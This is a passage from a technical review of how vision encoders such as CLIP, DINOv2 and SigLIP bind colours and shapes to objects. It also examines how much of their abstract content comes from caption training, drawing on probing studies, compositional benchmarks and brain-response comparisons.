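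$$I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

measured in bits. A probe's loss can never be below $H(O \mid Z)$, so $H(O)$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the binding information. A second version subtracts whatever the vector reveals about $F$, the list of properties present:

$$I(O; Z \mid F) = I(O; Z) - I(F; Z).$$

If we know that a scene contains two objects, that one is red and the other blue, and that one is a square and the other a circle, only two pairings of color and shape are possible, and the missing information is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right pairing a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, so it recovers 0.85 bits.

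Huang and colleagues used much harder scenes. Each had 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. This gives 39.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects, of which 32.9 remain once the list of properties is known. The table gives their results for DINOv2-large.

| Vectors | Probe | Bits about objects (of 39.9) | Bits beyond the list of properties (of 32.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
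| Class token | Linear | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Class token | Quadratic | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Class token | Deep network | 19.4 | 13.9 |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 36.8 | 31.0 |

The class token contains at least 48.5% of the binding information, and the patch tokens at least 92.2%. A quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of numbers in the vector, recovers nearly as much from the class token as a deep network does. A simpler version, which scores each object by multiplying a colour reading by a shape reading, recovers only 2.4 bits less than the full quadratic probe.

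Huang and colleagues tested CLIP's class token together with the average of its patch tokens, on scenes with seven colours and seven shapes. ViT-L/14 contained 47.7% of the information that a list of properties leaves out, and a version that takes larger images contained 56.4%, compared with 41.8% for DINOv2. On photographs labelled with objects and their colours, the two CLIP models contained 45.8% and 46.4%.

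A weakness of this measure is that it also credits a vector for counting. Suppose a scene shows three of the four combinations of red or blue with square or circle. All four properties are present whichever combination is missing. But if only one object is red and only one is a square, the missing combination must be the red square. A vector that held only the count of each property would therefore get a perfect score.

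In the 18-object scenes, the number of objects of each colour and each shape could supply roughly 20 of the 32.9 bits. These counts could therefore account, in principle, for all 13.9 bits in DINOv2's class token, but not for all 31.0 bits in the patch tokens.

### One small object in a crowd

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, use a test that a probe can't pass by counting. Each picture has one small target, a red, yellow or purple circle or triangle, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of those objects share the target's colour and others share its shape. The probe has to classify the target as one of the six combinations of colour and shape.

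Each test picture also has an edited copy in which the target swaps its colour, its shape or both with other objects. The copy has the same number of objects of each colour and each shape as the original. A probe gets credit only if it is right about both versions, so it can't succeed by counting. Random guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time.

The experiment compares four ways of reading a frozen encoder's last layer. One uses the encoder's own summary vector, and another the plain average of the patch tokens. The third is a foveated probe, named after the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision. It learns a query $q$ and computes a weighted average of the patch tokens $x_i$:

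$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\cdot q / T}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{LN}(x_j)\cdot q / T}},$$

where LN is layer normalisation and $T$ sets how sharply the weights concentrate. Nobody tells the probe where the target is. The fourth, an oracle, averages only the tokens at the target's true location.

| Encoder | Summary vector | Average of patches | Foveated | Oracle |
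|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8.7% | 2.6% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| SigLIP | 3.2% | 3.5% | 93.5% | 99.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

A probe on SigLIP's summary vector was right every time when the target was alone on a white background. In crowded pictures scored without their edited copies, its accuracy was 42 to 62%, depending on the number of objects. The probe did much better on single pictures than on pairs because it relied on the overall colours and shapes in the picture. For example, its accuracy rose with more objects in the target's colour and fell with more objects in the other possible target shape. When a swap leaves the totals of each colour and shape unchanged, the probe tends to give the same answer as before, which is now wrong.

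A simple formula explains why averaging fails. If the edit affects $M$ of $N$ patches and changes their tokens by $\Delta\bar{x}$ on average, the average of all patches changes by only

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{M}{N}\,\Delta\bar{x}.$$

SigLIP splits an image into 729 patches, so a target that covers four of them contributes about 0.5% of the average. Changes to the other objects affect the average far more. The formula doesn't strictly apply to the summary vector, which isn't a plain average, but that vector performed about as badly.

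The patch tokens' strong performance is less surprising because each token belongs to one place in the image. If that place contains only one object, the colour and shape encoded in its token must belong together. Raw pixels bind properties in the same way. Neither Michalkiewicz and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested an untrained encoder, which would show how much of the binding in patch tokens comes from training.

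Photographs are much harder. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked two questions about each photograph, such as the colour of the upper animal and the colour of the lower one, and again required both answers to be right. With SigLIP's summary vector, both were right for 3.8% of pairs, compared with 2.3% for a probe given only the questions. A foveated probe whose query came from the question reached 17.0%, and an oracle given the right location reached 33.0%. Noisy colour labels partly explain why even the oracle scored low. The foveated probe may have scored lower still partly because it had to work out which animal was "upper".

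### Why the results seem to conflict

These studies appear to disagree about how much binding information remains in a single vector for the whole image. The table uses CLIP's results where the papers report them.

| | Koishigarina and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Michalkiewicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects per scene | 2 | 18 | 11 to 51 |
| Encoder | CLIP | DINOv2 | CLIP |
| Task | Colour of a named object | Which of 64 objects are present | Colour and shape of a small target, before and after an exchange |
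| Whole-image vector | 95–99% accuracy | 48.5% of the bits | 8.7% of pairs |
| Patch tokens | – | 92.2% of the bits | 99.2% of pairs |

The number of objects explains most of the difference. If the properties are known, matching them to two objects takes 1 bit of information, while matching them to 18 takes 32.9 bits. A vector could therefore hold all the information needed for two objects but only a small part of what is needed for 18. Koishigarina and colleagues saw the same decline when they added objects to their CLEVR scenes. Accuracy for CLIP's image embeddings fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many, but it stayed above 80% for caption embeddings.

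How good a probe looks also depends on the measure used. The deep network that recovered 48.5% of the bits was right 90% of the time about whether a given object was present, but always answering "absent" would be right 72% of the time.

Linear probes can recover which properties belong to which object when an image has two objects, but they recover almost no binding when it has 18. In Michalkiewicz and colleagues' pictures, however, nonlinear probes on the whole-image vectors failed as badly as linear ones, so the simplicity of linear probes doesn't explain the failure in those scenes. The targets were small, and small objects have little influence on the whole-image vector.

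When a scene has a few large objects, CLIP's embedding contains information about which properties belong to which object, but ordinary comparison with captions uses almost none of it. As the number of objects grows, the embedding becomes more like a list of what is present, with rough counts, while the patch tokens keep nearly all the information about which properties belong together. The third premise therefore holds for the embedding at most in very simple scenes, and only when a trained probe is used to read it.

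### Whether a single vector could ever be enough

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem is more basic, because no assignment of unit vectors to pictures and captions could meet all the demands on an ideal CLIP. If they were right, no training could fix binding as long as CLIP kept its single similarity score.

Lo restates these demands and shows that vectors can satisfy them. With $N$ numbers per vector, the vectors can be arranged so that, for any scene of up to $N/2$ objects, every object present scores higher than every absent one, and the right caption scores higher than all others. An embedding with 512 numbers can therefore handle scenes of up to 256 objects. Proving this impossible would require some further assumption about the encoder or its training.

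One such assumption is that captions with similar wording should have similar vectors, which helps a model handle paraphrases. Let $t$ and $t'$ be the vectors of a caption and its swapped version, and let $i$ be the vector of the picture. The margin by which the picture prefers the right caption is $i \cdot (t - t')$. Since $i$ has length 1, the margin can't exceed the distance between $t$ and $t'$. If both captions also have a cosine similarity of at least $1 - \delta$ with a neutral caption that lists the same words without pairing them, each lies within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of it, so

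$$i \cdot (t - t') \le \lVert t - t' \rVert \le 2\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

Lo measured both distances for 18 published text encoders on 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. In every model, the actual distance between a caption and its swapped version was 25 to 35% of the ceiling. The encoders could therefore place swapped captions about three times as far apart without making either less similar to the neutral caption, so the need for that similarity doesn't explain why they are so close together. The percentage doesn't measure how often a model binds colours to objects correctly.

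| Text encoder | Distance between swapped captions | Ceiling | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.237 | 0.936 | 25% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.293 | 1.131 | 26% |
| SigLIP 2, base | 0.299 | 0.940 | 32% |
| NegCLIP | 0.320 | 0.916 | 35% |

NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned with swapped captions as wrong answers, reaches the largest share of its ceiling. This fits the incentive argument, although fine-tuning also gave it new data.

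Even CLIP's distance of 0.237 isn't small, since at a temperature of 0.01, a similarity difference of that size would make the right caption overwhelmingly more likely than the swapped one. CLIP still does little better than chance because the direction from one caption to the other is almost unrelated to the difference between the pictures. This evidence doesn't rely on probes, and it supports Koishigarina and colleagues' diagnosis of a mismatch.

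### Relations and word order

A scene description also includes how objects are arranged. "A dog to the left of a cat" and "a cat to the left of a dog" have the same objects with the same properties, so a plain sum of object vectors would be identical for both pictures, even if it bound fur colours to the right animals. Position-specific vectors explain more of the variance in Uselis and colleagues' scenes than plain ones do, so some information about position survives. The gain was 9 points on PUG:SPARE, 5 on CLEVR, and 2 on a flat version of CLEVR.

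SugarCrepe tests these demands separately by pairing each photograph with a correct caption and a wrong one that differs in one respect. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports the following scores for SigLIP ViT-B/16, where chance is 50%.

| Change in the wrong caption | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One object replaced by another | 95.3% |
| An object added | 89.1% |
| One property replaced by another | 86.7% |
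| A property added | 83.8% |
| Properties of two objects exchanged | 71.5% |
| The relation replaced by another | 70.3% |
| Two objects exchanged | 60.0% |

SigLIP does well when the wrong caption mentions something absent from the picture, but much worse when all the objects are right and only their arrangement is wrong. When the wrong caption swaps two objects' properties, scores are higher than on the synthetic scenes, probably because real captions pair some properties and objects more often than others. If "a green lawn and a white dog" becomes "a white lawn and a green dog", a model can reject the caption just because green dogs are rare.

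A similar shortcut affects ARO, a benchmark from Yuksekgonul and colleagues. Part of it tests whether models prefer a caption to scrambled versions of itself, but Lo points out that one can often spot the scrambled text without looking at the picture. Koishigarina and colleagues report these accuracies for the ViT-B/32 model, with both corrected versions trained on COCO captions.

| Test | CLIP | CLIP with linear map | NegCLIP |
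|---|---|---|---|
| Properties exchanged (ARO) | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Relation reversed (ARO) | 63% | 82% | 81% |
| Original word order, Flickr captions (ARO) | 60% | 84% | 91% |
| Original word order, COCO captions (ARO) | 48% | 81% | 86% |
| Objects or properties exchanged (SugarCrepe) | 62% | 74% | 75% |

The linear map improves relations by 19 points without changing either encoder, so the embeddings must differ in some relevant way. But part of the gain may come from learning which captions sound normal. Part of the score $x \cdot (Ay)$ comes from the average image embedding and depends only on the caption, so the map can learn to give odd captions low scores whatever the picture shows. This shortcut doesn't help with the synthetic scenes, where a red cube with a blue sphere is as common as a blue cube with a red sphere. The smaller gains on SugarCrepe, whose wrong captions are fluent,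 are probably closer to the real improvement.

Relations can also be nested, as in "the dog next to the man who is holding a red umbrella". Lo analyses one natural way of encoding such structures, in which each phrase's vector is a normalised sum of its parts, after each part has been multiplied by a vector for its role. If every phrase has $b$ parts, exchanging two items at depth $D$ changes the similarity of the final vectors by

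$$m(D) = 2\,b^{-D}.$$

With two parts per phrase, the change is 1 at the first level, 0.5 at the second and 0.25 at the third. In simulations with 512 numbers per vector, random overlap between vectors set a detection threshold of about 0.44, so only two levels were readable. Because the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the vector's length, each further level requires a vector four times as long. The limit applies to encoders that use this scheme, and nobody has shown that CLIP uses it.

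A system that receives all the patch tokens isn't limited to what fits into one vector. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether three chatbots, two from the Qwen2-VL family and one from Gemma 3, get the order of objects from these tokens. It replaced the encoder's tokens for a picture with tokens from a mirrored version and checked how the chatbots' answers changed. The chatbots gave more probability to the answers expected if the tokens carried both the objects' absolute positions and their relative order. When only the language model's representation of the order could carry over, the answers followed relative order alone. The absolute positions must therefore have come from the image encoder.

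## How much of the abstraction is due to language

According to the fourth premise, these encoders owe their high-level content to training on captions. Captions could contribute in three ways. They could create the abstractions, so that an encoder trained without text would never group guitars with loudspeakers. They could determine which abstractions reach the output, because training rewards those that match what people tend to write about. Or they could align image vectors with word vectors, so that words can be matched to abstractions the image encoder would have learned anyway. The evidence is strong that captions align the vectors, fairly good that they select among abstractions, and weak that they create them.

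### How captions could teach an abstraction

SimCLR, an older method that uses no text, has a loss similar to CLIP's, but it matches two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture instead of a picture and its caption. A network trained this way can learn that two crops of one dog belong together. Cropping and recolouring can't turn a photograph of a banana into a pencil sketch of one, but both pictures may have the caption "banana". Captions can therefore link pictures that look nothing alike, which is presumably how a CLIP neuron came to respond to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

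An encoder trained only on images can learn some of the same links indirectly. One crop of a concert photograph may show a guitar and another a loudspeaker, and training the encoder to give the two crops similar embeddings also makes its embeddings of guitars and loudspeakers more similar. Objects that often appear in the same picture can become a category this way, without any text. A "music" feature in CLIP is therefore weak evidence that the abstraction came from language, unless an image-only encoder trained on the same pictures lacks that feature.

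### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Most comparisons don't meet that condition. CLIP trained on about 300 times as many images as the usual ImageNet classifier, so any difference between them could come from the number or variety of images. Radford and colleagues name scale as a crucial difference between CLIP and earlier encoders that learned from captions, some of which trained on only 100,000 to 200,000 images. One of these smaller-scale encoders was ConVIRT, and CLIP's method is a simplified version of it.

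*Language modulates vision* (2025) compares three networks as models of the brain's visual areas: CLIP's image encoder, a classifier, and MoCo v3, which learns from images alone. All three use the ResNet-50 design, but CLIP was trained on a far larger dataset than the other two, so matching the architecture isn't enough to isolate the effect of language.

The ranking in which DINOv2 placed no higher than 60th of 210 has the same problem. DINOv2's 142 million training pictures resemble those in ImageNet, which has few signs, charts or documents, and questions about images often involve these.

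To isolate the effect of captions, a comparison needs to use the same images, number of training examples, architecture and size, image resolution, and readout. Even then, an encoder trained only on the images benefits from what people chose to write about, because CLIP-style datasets select images by their captions.

Category labels give a model less linguistic information than captions do, but more than images alone. A classifier is trained with a category number instead of the word "violin", but people used words to decide which pictures share that number, so the labels carry some of the structure of language.

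### Features for morbidity and music

An early argument that captions create new abstractions came from Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* Like Goh and colleagues, they generated pictures that strongly activate a unit, here by adjusting the picture $x$ to increase

$$\sum_p f_p(x),$$

where $f_p$ is the unit's activation on patch $p$. They penalised pixel noise and averaged over shifted and recoloured copies, then looked up the ImageNet photographs that activated the same unit most. This worked for the 3,072 units in the middle of each MLP, but gave mostly meaningless patterns for the queries, keys and values of the attention heads.

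Ghiasi and colleagues describe one unit in layer 10 of a CLIP transformer as a feature for morbidity and another unit as a feature for music. The picture generated for the morbidity unit resembled skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. The picture generated for the music unit showed a disco ball, and the unit responded to photographs of loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. They also found units that seem to correspond to phrases, such as one for scenes viewed from above. In transformers trained as classifiers, they instead found units for single objects or common backgrounds.

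The difference makes sense given the training, because an ImageNet classifier has to separate loudspeakers from record players, whereas a caption about a party could accompany a picture of either. But the evidence consists of selected examples without counts, and the models were trained on different pictures as well as with different supervision. The progression with depth may also not need captions, since the paper's classifiers went from edges and textures to parts and then whole objects too. Dorszewski and colleagues' neuron labels likewise moved from colours to objects in all three of their encoders trained without captions.

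### Linear maps into a language model

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) compared image encoders by how well a language model could describe pictures from their features. They froze each encoder and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained only a linear map between them on about 3 million captioned pictures. BEIT had learned to fill in hidden patches of pictures without labels or text, NF-ResNet-50 had learned ImageNet's categories, and CLIP had learned from captions. They also tested a second version of BEIT, fine-tuned to classify the same pictures it had first trained on.

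The table gives CIDEr scores on two image sets, COCO and NoCaps. NoCaps includes many objects that are rare in COCO's captions. The last column gives the share of animal photographs whose generated caption named the right animal.

| Encoder | Supervision | NoCaps | COCO | Right animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet-50, untrained | None | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | Images only | 18.9 | 22.3 | 13% |
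| NF-ResNet-50 | Category labels | 28.5 | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT, fine-tuned | Images, then category labels | 45.3 | 51.0 | – |
| CLIP | Captions | 43.9 | 54.9 | 59% |

Merullo and colleagues conclude that linguistic supervision plays a key role in forming concepts. The results for the three main encoders fit that conclusion, but the encoders also differ in almost everything besides linguistic supervision. CLIP and NF-ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, while BEIT is a transformer. The language model received 144 vectors per picture from CLIP, 196 from BEIT and only 2 from NF-ResNet-50.

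The two versions of BEIT make a much better comparison, because they share an architecture and a set of training images. Training with category labels more than doubled BEIT's caption scores and put it slightly ahead of CLIP on NoCaps. So labels can provide most of the benefit that seemed to come from captions here, without training the encoder on sentences.

When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it was about as closely related to the right one as in CLIP's mistakes. Both averaged 0.80 on a scale based on distance in a taxonomy of words. Merullo and colleagues infer that BEIT conveys coarse visual properties, such as having flippers, but not exact categories. The comparison understates the other encoders' advantage over BEIT because each average covers only that encoder's own mistakes. BEIT failed on many easy pictures, while CLIP's failures were presumably on harder ones.

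BEIT's difficulty with names is only partly a problem of alignment with text. Linear probes, which don't depend on that alignment, also read fine categories less accurately from BEIT than from the other two trained encoders. But BEIT is a poor example of image-only training in general, because it learns by filling in patches, which is one of several possible training tasks and a weak one for learning categories. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested linear probes on ImageNet and found 86.0% accuracy for DINOv2, which is also trained only on images, and 86.4% for MetaCLIP, a large open reproduction of CLIP.

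### The same pictures with and without captions

A set of nine models called SLIP comes close to the controlled design. According to *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, the models combine three sizes of vision transformer with three training methods (SimCLR, CLIP's caption matching, and both together), all trained on the same 15 million images. The study used encoders to predict how people feel about photographs. OpenAI's CLIP did better than image-only models, and caption training still had an advantage within the SLIP set, so the gain can't come only from CLIP's larger training set.

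However, feelings about a photograph are an unusual test, and captions may be especially informative about them. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, also used the SLIP models to predict brain responses and got mixed results. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) found that caption training brought encoders closer to human learning behaviour when data size and architecture were held constant. It also cites evidence that classifiers trained on a private collection of 3 billion labelled pictures can predict people's similarity judgements better than CLIP.

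Fan and colleagues ran the comparison at a much larger scale. They trained CLIP models on 2 billion image-text pairs from the MetaCLIP collection, and trained DINOv2-style models, called Web-DINO, on the images alone. The models in both families had 1 to 7 billion parameters, and each saw the same number of images at the same resolution. To test an encoder, they froze it, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B, and trained the connection and the language model to answer questions about images. The scores cover 16 benchmarks in four equally weighted groups.

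For encoders with 2 billion parameters, the accuracies in percent were:

| Encoder | Training pictures | General | Knowledge | Vision-centred | Text and charts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All, with captions | 72.2 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| Web-DINO | All | 72.8 | 47.1 | 56.4 | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Web-DINO | Those containing text (50.3%) | 73.0 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 33.2 | 53.4 |
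| Web-DINO | Charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 70.7 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 40.4 | 53.7 |

When both encoders were trained on all the pictures, CLIP led by 2.2 points, entirely because it was better at reading text and charts. On the other three groups of questions, CLIP averaged 58.7% and Web-DINO 58.8%. If captions were necessary for abstract content, we would expect CLIP to lead on general questions and questions requiring knowledge, where recognising objects and situations matters most.

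The gap in reading text also shrank with scale. CLIP improved little beyond 3 billion parameters, whereas Web-DINO kept improving and had the higher overall average from 5 billion on. With 7 billion parameters and 8 billion training examples, it matched CLIP on text and charts. Larger models did no better when Fan and colleagues trained them on ImageNet instead, so the gains depended on the variety of the web pictures.

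Training on pictures that contain text had an even larger effect, raising the score on text and charts by 13.6 points. The 1.3% subset has about 26 million pictures, and the encoder trained on each one roughly 77 times. The comparison with CLIP isn't fair, because CLIP didn't train on the filtered pictures. Language still played a part in choosing the pictures, because Fan and colleagues used a chatbot to find the ones with text. But the encoder learned from pixels alone, so an encoder can learn to represent printed words without captions.

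Even in the unfiltered comparison, the two methods have different training recipes, and DINOv2 processes several crops of every picture, so equal numbers of pictures don't mean equal computation. As with other chatbots, some of the accuracy comes from the language model. An older image-only encoder trained on ImageNet still averaged 45.2%, so the 2.2-point gap is more substantial than it looks on a scale from 0 to 100.

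The SLIP results and those of Fan and colleagues are compatible if captions mainly make learning more efficient. Captions give an advantage with 15 million pictures, a smaller or narrower one with 2 billion, and none overall for the largest encoders. The image encoder in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has about 0.3 billion parameters, fewer than any encoder Fan and colleagues tested, so captions may have mattered more for it than for its larger successors.

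### Brain responses as a yardstick

Neuroscientists have also used brain responses to photographs to test encoders for high-level content. In an encoding model, a regression predicts the activity of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, from an encoder's vectors. Representational similarity analysis involves no such fitting. It measures how different each pair of pictures is in the encoder and in the brain responses, then correlates the two sets of differences.

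In *Better models of human high-level visual cortex emerge from natural language supervision*, Wang, Kay and colleagues (2023) found that a ResNet-50 version of CLIP explained 79% of the variance in the best-predicted voxel's responses to new pictures. It predicted responses in high-level visual areas substantially better than an ImageNet classifier did. Part of this improvement came from scenes with people, which captions often mention and ImageNet's categories almost entirely omit. In comparisons that controlled for architecture and training data, language supervision made a larger difference than dataset size or diversity.

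*High-level visual representations in the human brain* made a more controlled comparison. It trained ten networks to predict a language model's vectors for the captions of 48,000 COCO photographs, and ten more to predict the object categories in the same photographs. Both groups had the same architecture and random starting points. The caption-trained networks matched higher visual areas significantly better, and this also held with a ResNet-50 architecture. Category labels were about equally easy to decode from both groups, but caption vectors were harder to decode from the category-trained networks.

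This is good evidence that captions are a richer target than lists of objects. It is weaker evidence about whether language itself matters, because people supplied both targets. The caption vectors also barely depended on word order. Scrambling a caption's words gave a vector that correlated at 0.91 with the original, so a network could match this target with little information about who is doing what to whom.

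*Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (Thorat, Doerig and colleagues, 2026) added the missing condition, a network trained without language. The researchers simulated the sequence of places a person would look in a COCO photograph and cut out seven small glimpses in that order. A frozen SimCLR encoder turned each glimpse into a vector, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, learned to predict the vector of the next glimpse. Two other networks with the same architecture were trained on the same photographs, one to predict caption vectors and the other to predict object categories.

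The network trained on the caption target again did better than the one trained on the category target, explaining a share of variance 0.017 higher in the ventral visual cortex, which includes areas for objects and scenes. But the network trained to predict the next glimpse explained a share 0.075 higher than the caption network did. The glimpse vectors themselves explained about 0.10. Once Thorat and colleagues accounted for the glimpse network, the caption network explained almost nothing more. They suggest that earlier matches between language models and the brain mainly reflect which things occur together in scenes, information that captions and glimpses both contain.

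The comparison somewhat favours glimpse prediction, because Thorat and colleagues chose the size of the recurrent network to suit that task, and because its target changed at every step while the caption target stayed the same for the whole photograph. Still, a purely visual task produced the better match, through the same indirect route that could give an image-only encoder a "music" feature.

A comparison with monkeys points to the same conclusion. *Is visual cortex really “language-aligned”?* (Conwell, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024) used three kinds of model to predict the responses of four people and six macaques to 1,000 photographs. The scores are average correlations between predicted and actual responses in high-level visual areas.

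| Model | Humans | Macaques |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, given only captions | 0.332 | 0.343 |
| Vision models trained without text | 0.365 | 0.441 |
| Vision models trained with captions | 0.365 | 0.415 |

Training with captions made no difference to predictions of human responses, and the small difference for macaques is well within the uncertainty. Language models predicted the macaque responses about as well as the human ones, though macaques have no language. A language model can therefore predict responses in visual cortex even when language did not shape that cortex. It is more likely that captions reflect regularities already present in visual scenes.

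These results conflict with Wang, Kay and colleagues' conclusion about language, but how well a model predicts the brain may be too blunt a measure to settle the matter. Conwell, Prince and colleagues, in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared 224 models and found that many with clearly different representations predicted the brain equally well. They suspect the standard methods are too flexible. Chen and Bonner (2025) report in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that a network reduced to fewer than ten dimensions that it shares with other networks loses little of its similarity to the brain. Anything specific to caption training could easily lie outside those dimensions.

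Brain scores are an even poorer test of scene descriptions. When Thorat and colleagues gave their best network the direction and distance of each eye movement, it predicted the next glimpse more accurately but matched the ventral visual cortex less well. So a network can score well by representing which things occur together, without representing how they are arranged.

### Naming, selection and abstraction

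Captions clearly supply the alignment between images and text. Fan and colleagues say the main limitation of their image-only encoders is that they cannot do zero-shot classification, because no text encoder shares their embedding space. However, training a text encoder to match a finished image encoder can add the alignment later. Merullo and colleagues used an even simpler connection, a linear map from BEIT to GPT-J. GPT-J then wrote partly accurate captions, even though BEIT had been trained without text or labels.

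Some alignment with language appears even when an image encoder is trained without captions. Fan and colleagues tested whether Web-DINO and two Llama language models arrange matching pictures and captions similarly, without training the models to match each other. The similarity increased when they replaced DINOv2's training pictures with web pictures, and increased most when Web-DINO saw more examples. The comparison covers only which items are close to each other, so a text encoder would still have to learn the direction for "dog". But the result suggests that captions attach names to a structure that images alone can largely produce.

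The best evidence that captions influence what an encoder keeps comes from comparing CLIP and Web-DINO at 2 billion parameters. When both were trained on the same images, captions made printed words easier to use, while image-only training did slightly better on vision-centred questions. This fits the single-layer results, in which Perception Encoder's last layers lost spatial detail that DINOv2's kept. Other training choices also influence what an encoder keeps. Category labels made BEIT's features much better for naming things, and a different selection of training images changed Web-DINO's reading score more than captions did.

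The claim that captions create the abstractions has the least support. Encoders trained without captions also progress from colours in early layers to objects in later ones, and ImageNet categories are about as easy to decode from them. One such encoder, DINOv2, represents simple scenes largely as sums of object vectors. Captions could still be necessary for categories whose members neither look alike nor appear together, such as things that share only a name. Testing this would require counting features like "morbidity" in each layer of CLIP and Web-DINO models of the same size. None of these studies did that, so the best evidence on captions so far concerns what people can extract from an encoder, not how its layers produce it.
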